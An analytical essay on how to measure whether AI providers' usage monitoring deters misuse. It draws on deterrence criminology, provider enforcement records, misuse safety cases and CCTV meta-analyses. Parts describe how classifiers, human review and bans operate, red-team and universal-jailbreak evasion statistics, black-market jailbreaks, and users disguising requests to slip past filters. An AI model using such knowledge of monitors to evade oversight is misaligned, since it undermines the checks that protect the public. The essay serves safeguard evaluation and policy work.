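# How to measure whether monitoring of AI use deters misuse

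## What monitoring of AI use is, and what it means for it to deter

Usage monitoring means logging what users ask of an AI system and how it responds, and having software or people review those logs. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, both do this to find misuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) defines misuse as a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm against its developer's wishes. A company that finds misuse can warn the user, close the account or call the police.

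Many people also expect monitoring to discourage some users from attempting misuse at all, which criminologists call deterrence. Deterrence is much harder to measure than the number of closed accounts, because a request that someone decides not to send doesn't appear in the log.

### From a request to a police report

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT how to get a weapon past the guards at a named building. This is a misuse attempt, which means an effort to get prohibited help, whether or not it succeeds or anyone notices. The model may well refuse, since OpenAI trains it to refuse requests for tactics or planning that could enable violence. Either way, software on the company's systems examines the request and the answer. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the tools, including classifiers (programs that score a text for signs of a violation), reasoning models, blocklists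 and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. Other people can also report content.

Human reviewers read a flagged conversation in context, along with the user's earlier behaviour, and then dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the conversation up for closer investigation. An earlier OpenAI post, quoted in CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026), described the reviewers of violent threats as "a small team", and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* portrays a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages. According to Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, rules and thresholds trigger some actions automatically, while people audit the software and decide the edge cases.

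If the request about the guards does break the rules, the user may get a warning, temporarily lose some or all access, or be banned. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, legal requirements and any earlier violations. OpenAI can extend a ban to the person's other accounts, and it tries to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.

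OpenAI reports users to the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reported that it made more than 200 such referrals that quarter, though the company gave no figures for earlier quarters or for arrests. In one case, OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his son. The FBI informed Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and Brazilian authorities held the man for 54 days. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. Anthropic also makes referrals. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, described a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas.

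Reports of child sexual abuse material are handled separately and are far more numerous. They go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house that reviews them and forwards them to police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for January to June 2026. This is not a count of offenders, because OpenAI may submit several reports about the same user or the same piece of content, as it explains in its child safety report for early 2025.

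One real case went through most of these stages. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of a person who, months later, carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company considered alerting Canadian police but decided that the activity fell short of its threshold. It banned the account and took no further action. In a letter to Canada's AI minister after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, disclosed that the shooter had used a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public. O'Leary added that OpenAI had since made its referral criteria more flexible and would now report the first account. *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British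 Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reports that the province later sued the company over its failure to notify the authorities.

### Four ways to reduce harm

Monitoring could have affected the request about the guards at several points. The user might have thought about the consequences and never typed it. This is deterrence, in which people choose not to attempt misuse because they expect to be caught and punished. Once the user has typed the request, a refusal or a filter can still stop the attempt, which is blocking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate layers. However, both can act on the same request. For example, OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes systems that detect and block an attempt, after which the company bans the account.

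A ban works by incapacitation, which means it prevents further attempts by removing access, whatever the user wants. The term comes from criminology, where it refers to the crimes that prison averts by physically isolating offenders (Nagin, *Deterrence*). A ban incapacitates less than prison does, because it closes only one account at one company and a determined person can look for another.

Monitoring can also improve later defences. In August 2026, an investigation into AI-generated social media posts led OpenAI to a much larger Russian influence operation built around a fake think tank, which it exposed in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). By then, the company had been publishing such cases for over two years. Nimmo (2025), in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, counted more than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024 and noted that OpenAI shares what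 it learns with partners where appropriate. This benefits people who encounter the next operation, perhaps on a different service.

Deterrence depends on what users believe, unlike filters and bans, which work even on users who don't expect them. Monitoring that nobody knows about deters nobody, however good the classifiers are, while a stern notice might deter people even if no one read the logs. The belief that matters is perceived detection risk, or how likely a user thinks it is that the provider would notice misuse and act on it.

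The usual definitions of monitoring leave out what users believe. Shah and colleagues describe it as detecting an attempt to access dangerous capabilities and responding so that the person cannot use them to cause severe harm. Monitoring could do all of that without changing any user's mind. If a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting) also relies on deterrence, it needs further evidence that monitoring deters people.

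Enforcement records are poor evidence that monitoring deters misuse. Nagin points out that incapacitation, which here means banning a user, happens only after deterrence has failed. A provider would ban nobody if its monitoring deterred everyone, but also if it detected nothing.

### Certainty, severity and speed

Deterrence theory goes back to Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham, and its basic terms have changed little since. Certainty is the probability that a sanction follows an offence. For a chatbot user, this is the chance that the provider notices misuse and acts on it. Severity is how harsh the sanction is, which could range from a warning to an arrest. Speed, which criminologists call celerity or immediacy, is the time between the offence and the sanction, including the wait while reviewers work through their queue.

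Certainty is itself a product of several probabilities, one for each stage:

P(ban) = P(flag) × P(reviewers confirm, given a flag) × P(ban, given confirmation)

If software flagged half of all attempts, reviewers confirmed 60% of those flags and the provider banned the user in half of the confirmed cases, the certainty of a ban would be 15% (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5). A provider could have an excellent classifier and still impose few sanctions because too few people read the flags.

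Theory alone doesn't establish that the certainty of a penalty should matter more than its severity, so the question needs data. A 10% chance of losing $1,000 and a 20% chance of losing $500 have the same average loss. In the economist Gary Becker's model from the late 1960s, which *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects* re-examines, people who like risk respond more to certainty, and people who dislike it respond more to severity.

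The evidence mostly suggests that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, reviews several careful studies of harsher punishment, most of which found little deterrent effect. In Florida, young people come under the much tougher adult courts at 18, but David Lee and Justin McCrary found no meaningful drop in offending at that age. Randi Hjalmarsson measured beliefs as well as behaviour. Young men who reached the age of adult jurisdiction raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points, but Hjalmarsson found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes. California's "three strikes" law is a partial exception. Arrest rates were about 20% lower among people facing the very long third-strike sentence than among a similar group who were not.

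Putting more police on the street consistently reduces crime. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, street robbery rose sharply but fraud rose much less, presumably because visible patrols had done little to deter fraud. Nagin argues that the certainty of *apprehension* deters, a narrower claim than the familiar one about the certainty of punishment, because almost all of the evidence concerns the chance of getting caught and very little concerns the stages that follow.

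Researchers agree less about the speed of punishment. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) ranks it second, after likelihood and ahead of severity. Nagin considers its effect ambiguous even in theory, since a person might reasonably prefer to get a punishment over with.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to chatbots. In Nagin's explanation, arrest deters partly through its informal consequences. Family and friends disapprove, and the person may lose a job or social standing, whatever sentence follows. A ban has few such consequences. OpenAI notes that most of its enforcement happens directly between the company and the user, so nobody else need find out. Even a near-certain ban might therefore deter little, particularly if a new account is easy to open. Nagin makes a related point about an experiment in which the imminent threat of a short jail term was a powerful incentive to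 pay overdue fines. He argues that the certainty of punishment worked because the punishment was unpleasant.

Police referrals have the reverse problem, since they are severe but, according to the published figures, rare. One hypothesis, which Paternoster and Iovanni attribute to Grasmick and Bryjak, is that severe punishment deters only when it is likely enough to be a credible threat. If that is right, a few well-publicised arrests will do little to deter users who think they have almost no chance of being detected.

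### Who is deterred, and how far

General deterrence is the effect that the threat of punishment has on anyone who might offend, and specific deterrence is the effect that punishment has on the person punished. Punishment may not deter the people who receive it. Nagin and two co-authors reviewed the evidence on prison and concluded that, compared with sanctions such as probation, it has no effect on reoffending or slightly increases it.

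Specific deterrence is also difficult to observe with AI systems. A ban incapacitates the account, so its inactivity afterward is not evidence of what the owner would now like to do. Behavior after a warning is more informative because the user keeps access and can choose whether to try again.

Deterrence can also be partial, so that people misuse AI less often but don't stop. Tyler concludes that people's estimates of risk often, though not always, affect how frequently they break rules. A user who would have asked for help with ten scam messages might ask for three. Or the user might still ask for all ten but hide the requests better, by wrapping each one in an innocent story or spreading them over several accounts. Both responses reduce the number of flags, but only the first reduces misuse.

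Monitoring is also unlikely to deter everyone equally. According to a guide to deterrence for legislators from the Minnesota House of Representatives, consciously planned crimes are easier to deter than those arising from addiction or sudden emotion. By that logic, monitoring is more likely to deter a fraud ring that is choosing its tools than a person typing threats in a crisis.

### The counterfactual

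Saying that monitoring deterred misuse means comparing what users did with the counterfactual, which is what the same users would have done over the same period without monitoring. The table below makes this comparison for five imaginary users over one month.

| User | Attempts with monitoring | Attempts without monitoring (never seen) | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | None: A had no interest in misuse |
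| B | 0 | 5 | Deterrence |
| C | 2 | 6 | Partial deterrence |
| D | 4 | 4 | None: D ignored the risk |
| E | 1 | 4 | Incapacitation: a ban after the first attempt |
| Total | 7 | 19 | 12 fewer attempts |

Monitoring prevented twelve attempts here, nine by deterrence and three by incapacitation. No provider could calculate this from its own records, because the third column describes a hypothetical month. The records would show one ban and at most seven attempts. In them, user A, who never posed a risk, would look the same as user B, the clearest success in the table.

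Researchers cannot observe how people subject to monitoring (the treatment group) would have behaved without it, so they estimate this from the behavior of people who are not monitored (the comparison group). This works only if the two groups would have behaved alike without the monitoring. Otherwise, the result suffers from selection bias.

The bias can be large enough to reverse the answer. Imagine that a provider closely monitors only the accounts it already considers risky. Those accounts make 7 misuse attempts per hundred users, and the rest make 2, so monitoring appears to add 5. Suppose, though, that the risky accounts would have made 12 without it. The arithmetic is then:

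observed difference (+5) = true effect (7 − 12 = −5) + selection bias (12 − 2 = +10)

Criminologists faced a similar problem decades ago. According to Nagin, studies in the 1960s and 1970s compared punishment and crime across US states, but crime rates and punishment influence each other, so the studies could not separate cause from effect. They also mixed deterrence with incapacitation, which is the prevention of crime by locking offenders up. With AI, the bias could just as easily make a provider's monitoring look more effective than it is. If a company announces its monitoring and the worst users leave for a competitor, the company will see less misuse even though the misuse has only moved, which researchers call displacement.

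Random assignment deals with selection bias directly, because chance decides who goes into which group. Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd tested police patrols by randomly assigning some high-crime locations to receive, on average, twice the patrols of the others. Total crime calls fell by between 6% and 13% relative to the comparison locations. This design required locations where patrols stayed the same, and a company that monitors every account has no such comparison group inside its own service.

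## Stating the deterrence claim so that it can be tested

A company has to decide what it is claiming before it looks for a comparison group. "Monitoring deters misuse" might mean that fewer people ask for prohibited help or that less harm follows, and either can be true without the other. Published safety arguments are a good place to look for a more exact claim, because they have to show how each safeguard lowers risk. Two of the most detailed, one hypothetical and one from Anthropic, mention bans or the police but rely almost entirely on how hard the safeguards are to get around.

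### Turning effort into risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk from misuse below a set threshold. Three of its authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models and their safeguards. The argument concerns novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who try to cause large-scale harm with an AI assistant's help. It counts an attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it. "Project" is a clearer word for this, since a misuse attempt can be a single message.

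The developer hires a red team, people whose job is to get past the safeguards, and records how long they take to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. An "uplift model" then converts that time into expected harm, using these inputs:

| Symbol | Meaning | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of projects per year | Expert judgement |
| D | Expected damage from each successful project | Expert judgement |
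| f(t) | Distribution of the time people will invest in a project | Expert judgement |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t with no assistant | Expert judgement |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards | Experts, using tests of the model's capabilities |
| Q | Harmful requests a novice makes per unit of time when there are no safeguards | Experts, using the same tests |
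| E(r) | Time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests | Red-team results |

In each scenario, the risk is the number of projects, times the damage from a success, times the average chance of success:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral takes the average over people who would give up after different lengths of time. Safeguards enter by stretching the time a project takes:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

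Here p_post is the chance of success with a safeguarded assistant. Suppose a novice who faces no safeguards needs ten weeks to reach a 5% chance of success. If evading the safeguards takes another ten weeks, the novice needs twenty weeks to reach the same 5%. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

One of the paper's printed equations uses p_pre, the curve for an assistant without safeguards, for the risk with no assistant. It should use p_none, which the paper defines for this purpose. As printed, the equation subtracts the risk of the unprotected assistant from the risk of the protected one, so the uplift could never be positive. The rest of the argument works once p_none replaces p_pre.

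To illustrate the difference, suppose there are 20 projects a year, people give up after ten weeks on average, and each week of work adds a fixed amount to the chance of success. Suppose also that evading the safeguards doubles the time needed.

| Scenario | Chance of success added per week | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 0.5% | 1.0 |
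| Assistant with safeguards | 0.25% | 0.5 |

The safeguards halve the risk from the assistant, but the assistant still adds 0.3 successes a year compared with a world without it. The printed equation would give −0.5, wrongly implying that releasing the assistant reduced the risk.

### Where fear of detection would enter

People in this model fail because they run out of the time they were willing to spend. That time comes from experts' estimates, and nobody observed a would-be attacker giving up. The model therefore assumes how far effort dissuades people and works out the consequences. Clymer and colleagues speak of barriers that "dissuade misuse", and AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* goes too far when it describes the model as estimating how far barriers "actually dissuade real-world misuse".

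The model does not include deterrence by fear. The number of projects is the same whether or not the developer releases the assistant, and the assistant affects risk only through its effect on time. Yet the hypothetical developer does monitor its users. It suspends and then bans people who keep making suspicious requests, and after the worst incidents a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities.

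Clymer and colleagues convert bans into added time. During the main evaluation, the developer leaves the red team's accounts open, tells members when they have done something that would normally lead to a ban, and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A separate red team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks on new accounts, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team cannot try. The method does not quantify the effect of reports to the authorities. A red teamer who triggers an alarm only gets a worse score, whereas a real user might go to prison, so red teamers' behavior cannot be used to estimate how many real users would stop for fear of being reported.

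Deterrence could change several quantities that the model holds fixed. Fewer people might start a project, which would lower a. Those who do start might quit earlier if every extra week gave the developer another chance to notice them, which would change f(t). In the model, novices send the same requests in the same order as they would to an assistant without safeguards, but someone afraid of a ban might leave out the most incriminating requests.

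The benefit of deterrence also depends on what deterred people do next, since it is easier to deter someone from using an AI system than from committing the crime. In the example above, suppose that monitoring deters 5 of the 20. If they abandon their projects, the expected number of successes falls from 0.5 to 0.375 a year. If they carry on without the assistant, it falls only to 0.425, so the benefit is two-fifths smaller.

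Leaving deterrence out of a risk estimate is defensible. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false and want the errors to overstate the risk. Omitting deterrence is safe in this sense, because if monitoring deters anyone, the true risk is lower than the estimate.

Holding the number of projects fixed can also hide risk, because a capable assistant might lead people to start projects they otherwise wouldn't. If the safeguarded assistant raised the number of projects from 20 to 25, it would lead to 0.625 successes a year, and the uplift would be 0.425 instead of 0.3. A developer that wants credit for lowering a through monitoring should also ask how much its product has raised a.

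The same assumption affects how quickly the developer must respond in an emergency. Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on any question. In their example, the risk crosses the threshold after three months, so a developer that reacts within one month is in time. The simulation assumes that news of the jailbreak does not change how often people begin projects. If some people had held off because they expected the safeguards to catch them, the news could lead them to begin, and the developer would have less time than in the simulation.

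Multiplying the final risk by a discount for deterrence would not solve the problem, because it could count fear of the police twice. An expert who estimates how long a novice would persist may already be picturing someone who has that fear.

### Anthropic's argument from difficulty

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) defends safeguards on a real product. They apply to models that might significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic expects such a person to need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months, and therefore a universal jailbreak that keeps working. It argues that such jailbreaks are hard to find and that it can quickly fix the weaknesses they exploit.

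The evidence that Anthropic's classifiers are hard to get past comes mainly from a public challenge using an earlier version. Of 339 people who got past them on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, only four did so on all eight. Those four spent an estimated 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33. To test how well weaknesses could be repaired, Anthropic trained a new classifier on variations of known attacks, which cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, though deploying it could take days longer. Anthropic concluded that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would generally be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

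None of these figures depends on what attackers fear. Anthropic planned to monitor conversations offline, with slower and more powerful classifiers than those that block answers in real time, but the purpose was to discover jailbreaks in use and measure how often people found them. Going to the police appears only as an example of how to remedy a breach. Anthropic's one claim about motivation is that few people have a reason to look for jailbreaks, because the classifiers block a narrow range of uses and legitimate users can apply for an exemption. That is an argument about low rewards, and it would hold even if nobody feared a penalty.

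Anthropic's discussion comes closest to deterrence in a passage about the black market. A person who bought a jailbreak there would have to accept "the additional risk of detection", one of several conditions that lead Anthropic to consider this route unlikely. Anthropic doesn't estimate how many buyers the risk would deter. The risk also comes from the purchase, so it would exist even if Anthropic never looked at a conversation.

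Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) makes much the same case and keeps the black-market passage. Anthropic had learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025, although it had taken longer than it hoped to fix those that researchers found privately. It had also lowered the priority of offline monitoring because the results were not "actionable enough". Whether results are actionable is a sensible test of a tool for finding jailbreaks, but it would be the wrong test of a deterrent, since monitoring could put people off without ever producing a useful lead.

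Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, in the same document, give detection a larger role. They would allow a developer to rely on quickly detecting and acting on violations if it could make a strong case that jailbreaks cannot reliably get around these measures. The developer could meet that standard without showing that monitoring had deterred anyone from attempting misuse.

Later documents from 2026 use similar reasoning. In its system card for the Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, Anthropic judged that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". It also began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models. The official reason, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog rud.is, is that some attacks look harmless one request at a time and become visible only across many. Anthropic had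 caught several attacks from compromised accounts or keys this way. Its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations that it "identified and disrupted", so somebody had already attempted them.

A lapse in monitoring does not test deterrence if users still expect to be watched. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse discovered in 2026, in which the company's biological weapons classifiers had not run on the traffic of roughly 50,000 contractors for eleven months. The setting that disabled blocking also stopped the logging of flags. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it changed its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". Anyone who did not know about the fault still had reason to expect that the company was watching,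 so the episode can show only what happens without blocking, not whether contractors behave well when they expect no monitoring.

### What deterrence adds to blocking

A developer that wants to include deterrence in its argument needs to know how much harm deterrence prevents that blocking would not have prevented. To return to ordinary misuse attempts, suppose people would make 1,000 of them without monitoring, and the developer's filters stop 60% of those they receive.

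| | Blocking alone | Blocking plus deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts people would otherwise make | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attempts deterred | 0 | 100 |
| Attempts made | 1,000 | 900 |
| Attempts blocked | 600 | 540 |
| Attempts that get through | 400 | 360 |

The two safeguards together prevent 640 attempts from succeeding, only 40 more than the filters would stop alone. Deterrence prevents 100 attempts, but the filters would have stopped 60 of them anyway. A developer that claimed 600 for blocking and another 100 for deterrence would count those 60 twice.

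In general, if deterrence removes a share d of the attempts and blocking stops a share b of the rest, the number that get through is:

N × (1 − d) × (1 − b) = 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 360

Deterrence adds less when the filters are better. If filters stop 95% of attempts, deterring the same 100 attempts would reduce the number that get through from 50 to 45.

This formula assumes that the deterred attempts are as easy to block as the others, which may well be false. Casual users might be the first to take a warning seriously, and their requests might also be the easiest to catch. If the filters would have stopped 90 of the 100 deterred attempts, deterrence prevents only 10 more successful attempts. If monitoring mainly deters skilled users, and 80 of their 100 attempts would have succeeded, it prevents 80. To work out the benefit, the developer therefore has to know what kinds of users were deterred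 as well as how many.

Fear of detection can reduce the number of misuse attempts while increasing the number that succeed. If the remaining users learn to disguise their requests, so that the filters stop 55% of them instead of 60%, then 405 of their 900 attempts get through, five more than with blocking alone. A safety case that relied on the 10% reduction in attempts would be wrong, even though the reduction was real.

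### A template for the claim

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives general advice in five steps: the developer states its requirements, lists its safeguards, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessments and decides whether all of this is sufficient. In the first step, the developer turns a rule, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks, into a requirement that safeguards prevent users from being able to break it. AISI also advises the developer to state which threat actors it has in mind and what it assumes.

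That requirement concerns what users are able to do. The underlying paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, has the same focus, defining misuse safeguards as technical interventions that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. To test deterrence, one has to measure whether users attempt misuse. Red teaming, one of the main kinds of evidence AISI suggests, cannot measure that, because developers pay red teamers to make those attempts.

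Still, the habit of turning a loose rule into a definite requirement is useful for deterrence claims. To test the vague claim "Our monitoring deters fraud," a company would have to settle at least six things.

| Part of the claim | What to decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Whose behaviour should change? | People opening new personal accounts |
| Misuse | What counts as an attempt? | Asking for a message that impersonates a bank to get money |
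| Change in monitoring | What is different, and do users know? | A notice at sign-up that the company reviews suspected fraud and closes accounts |
| Comparison | Compared with what? | Accounts opened in the same weeks, under the same monitoring, without the notice |
| Period | Over what time? | The first 90 days |
| Displaced harm | Which attempts still count if they move? | Those the same people make through other accounts at the company |

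The company should also name the smallest effect that would support its claim, or it can treat any decrease as a success. The rewritten version might be:

> Over the first 90 days, showing new personal users a notice about fraud reviews at sign-up reduces the share who ask for a message impersonating a bank by at least a fifth, compared with people who sign up in the same weeks without seeing the notice. Requests a person makes through another account at the company still count.

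This claim is much narrower than the original. It covers only the effect of a notice, because the company monitors both groups and some people who don't see the notice will already suspect that they are monitored. The company therefore couldn't use a positive result to estimate how much fraud there would be if it stopped monitoring. It also couldn't conclude that total fraud had fallen, because it can't see what people ask other services to do.

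Measuring the share of people who attempt misuse, instead of the total number of attempts, helps to separate deterrence from incapacitation. Banning someone after their first attempt lowers the total by preventing later attempts, but that person has already been counted in the share. However, the share misses partial deterrence, since a user who cuts back still counts as one person who tried. A company that cares about partial deterrence could report both figures and estimate separately how many attempts its bans prevented.

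If the notice leads some people to close the page and never return, the company should still count them in the denominator. Dropping them would leave a smaller and probably more determined group, which could make an effective notice look useless.

Fraud suits this example partly because it is common. The template also fits a claim about weapons projects, but a company would have so few cases to count that the result would mean little.

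The template can be applied to a real change, Anthropic's data retention rule. According to Anthropic's support page, the rule changes things only for organisations that previously had an arrangement under which the company kept no data. This looks like a ready-made experiment, in which monitoring increases for one group and stays the same for another.

Filling in the template reveals several problems. An organisation agrees to retention, but the person tempted to misuse the model could be an employee, or a thief with a stolen key, and may never hear about the rule. Organisations that refuse retention cannot use the models the rule covers, so those that remain are a self-selected group. The number of attempts before the change is the hardest part to fill in. Anthropic had not been keeping these customers' conversations, so it has no baseline unless it has other records, such as counts from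 its real-time filters. Once it begins to keep the conversations, it can find misuse that it would previously have missed, so the number of known attempts could rise even if the rule deterred some people.

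## What research on other kinds of surveillance leads one to expect

Once a company has stated its claim precisely, it needs to estimate how large an effect to look for. The estimate determines how much data a study needs and helps readers recognise an implausibly large result. The most useful evidence comes from older kinds of surveillance, above all closed-circuit television (CCTV) in streets, stations and car parks. Councils and police forces have used CCTV for decades, and researchers have counted crimes before and after many installations.

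### Forty years of cameras

The fullest summary is *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis that pooled 76 evaluations from four decades, 34 of them from the UK and 24 from the United States. It included only evaluations of schemes in which cameras were the main measure, and each had to count crimes before and after installation, both in the area with cameras and in a comparison area without them. It excluded areas with fewer than 20 crimes because such small numbers vary too much by chance.

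The four counts produce a "relative effect size":

| | Crimes before | Crimes after |
|---|---|---|
| Area with cameras | a | b |
| Comparison area | c | d |

relative effect size = (a × d) / (b × c)

If crimes fall from 100 to 80 where there are cameras and from 100 to 95 where there are none, the effect size is (100 × 95) / (80 × 100), or 1.19. A value above 1 suggests that the cameras reduced crime. The percentage reduction is 1 − 1/1.19, or about 16%, because 80 crimes is about 16% fewer than the 95 expected from the comparison area. The method therefore assumes that, without cameras, crime in both areas would have changed in the same proportion.

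The estimated effect of surveillance can depend heavily on the choice of comparison area. In Burnley, England, crime fell by 28% in the police beats that got cameras. *Effects of Closed Circuit Television Surveillance on Crime* (Welsh and Farrington, 2008) reports that it fell by 1% in the neighbouring beats and rose by 10% in the rest of the police division. The cameras appear to have cut crime by 27% when the neighbouring beats are the comparison, and by 35% when the rest of the division is.

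The average effect size across all 76 evaluations was 1.14. The College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)*, a summary for British police forces, expresses this as a 13% fall in crime. The table gives the main results, most of them from *CCTV Toolkit technical report* (Gaffney, Jolliffe and White, 2023).

| Group | Evaluations | Effect size (95% confidence interval) | Change in crime |
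|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76 | 1.14 (1.07 to 1.22) | 13% fall |
| Car parks | 8 | 1.59 (1.05 to 2.39) | 37% fall |
| Drug crime | 6 | 1.25 (1.01 to 1.55) | 20% fall |
| Vehicle crime | 23 | 1.16 (1.02 to 1.34) | 14% fall |
| Property crime | 22 | 1.16 (1.02 to 1.32) | 14% fall |
| Violent crime | 29 | 1.05 (0.95 to 1.16) | 5% fall, not significant |
| Disorder | 5 | 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16) | 1% rise, not significant |
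| Cameras alone | 36 | 1.08 (0.99 to 1.18) | 8% fall, not significant |
| Cameras with several other measures | 14 | 1.51 (1.22 to 1.88) | 34% fall |

Crime also fell by 12% in residential areas. In town and city centres, the most common setting, the 33 evaluations showed no significant effect overall. Seven found a decrease and three an increase.

For the overall fall, 13% is a better figure than the 10.1% that Gaffney and colleagues give, because they converted the effect size with a formula meant for odds ratios. An odds ratio compares two groups by the share of each that experienced an event, but these evaluations count crimes and contain no such shares. *The Relative Incident Rate Ratio Effect Size for Count-Based Impact Evaluations* (2022) calls "odds ratio" a misnomer for this kind of data.

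### How much the average can bear

A single evaluation gives an imprecise estimate unless the counts are large. Welsh and Farrington estimate the variance of the logarithm of the effect size as 1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d, then increase it because crime counts vary more than they would by chance alone. For the example above, this gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 1.88, which corresponds to a range from a 33% rise to a 47% fall. Wheeler, a criminologist, calculates that even in areas with 200 crimes at the start, a study can detect a fall only if it is more than 20%.

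Pooling the evaluations narrows this uncertainty. The simplest method assumes that cameras have the same true effect everywhere and weights each evaluation by 1/v, where v is its variance. A random-effects model lets the true effect vary from place to place and weights each evaluation by 1/(v + τ²), where τ² is the variance of the true effects. Adding τ² to every variance makes the weights more equal, which keeps a few very large evaluations from dominating the average. Welsh and Farrington used the random-effects model wherever results differed by more than chance could explain.

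Researchers call such differences heterogeneity, and the 2019 review has a great deal of it. Its I² statistic, which estimates how much of the variation between results is not due to chance, is 86.4%. The confidence interval of 1.07 to 1.22 therefore describes only the average scheme. Someone planning cameras for one new place needs a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new scheme would probably lie:

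prediction interval = exp(μ ± 1.99 × √(τ² + SE²))

Here μ is the logarithm of the average effect size and SE is its standard error. Using the figures above, a rough calculation that treats all 76 evaluations as equally precise gives a μ of 0.13, an SE of 0.033 and a τ of about 0.27. The resulting interval is 0.66 to 1.96, which means crime at a new site might do anything from rising by half to falling by half. Some of that spread must come from flaws in the evaluations, but the 13% average still can't be used to predict the effect on one street, let alone on a chatbot.

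The average would also mislead if evaluations of successful schemes were more likely to be published, a problem known as publication bias. Researchers guard against it by searching for unpublished evaluations, as Welsh and Farrington did, and by testing whether the pattern of results suggests that some are missing. Piza and colleagues also checked their data for it. The risk is greater with AI monitoring, because the company that runs it also holds the data and decides whether anyone else sees the results.

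Appraisers disagree about the quality of the 2019 review by Piza and colleagues. The College of Policing rates its evidence as strong. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which catalogues research on public programmes, records low confidence in the review without listing its reasons. Gaffney and colleagues also rate it low, because it does not mention a second person checking which studies to include or what data to extract. They also object that it has no table describing the evaluations and no assessment of how well each one guarded against bias.

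Two of their other marks look too harsh. Their scoring guide gives credit for any discussion of publication bias and for reporting a heterogeneity statistic. They acknowledge that the review has both but give it no credit for either. The remaining gaps are serious. The review pools randomised and non-randomised evaluations, and a reader cannot tell whether the weaker designs produced the larger effects.

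A narrower review suggests that study design does matter. *Surveillance cameras and crime* (Alexandrie, 2017) covers just seven studies, all of them either randomised trials or natural experiments (where some outside event decides who gets cameras). According to the summary in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Systematic Reviews of Video Surveillance in Public Places*, crime fell by 24% to 28% in public streets and urban subway stations, but cameras had no effect in parking facilities. Piza and colleagues found almost the reverse, with the largest effect in car parks and none in town centres.

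More recent work hasn't changed the general picture. *Crime place policy and politics* (2024) examines 17 systematic reviews of measures aimed at particular places, from policing to street improvements. Most of the measures reduced crime, and those involving the police generally did better. The reviews typically described the effects as modest to moderate.

### Why some schemes did better

In active monitoring someone watches the pictures live, while in passive monitoring they are recorded in case anyone needs them later. Schemes with active monitoring had an average effect size of 1.17, a 15% fall in crime, while passive schemes had an average of 1.02, which is indistinguishable from no effect. This looks like the most useful result for an AI company, which must decide whether to act on misuse as it happens or review logs afterwards.

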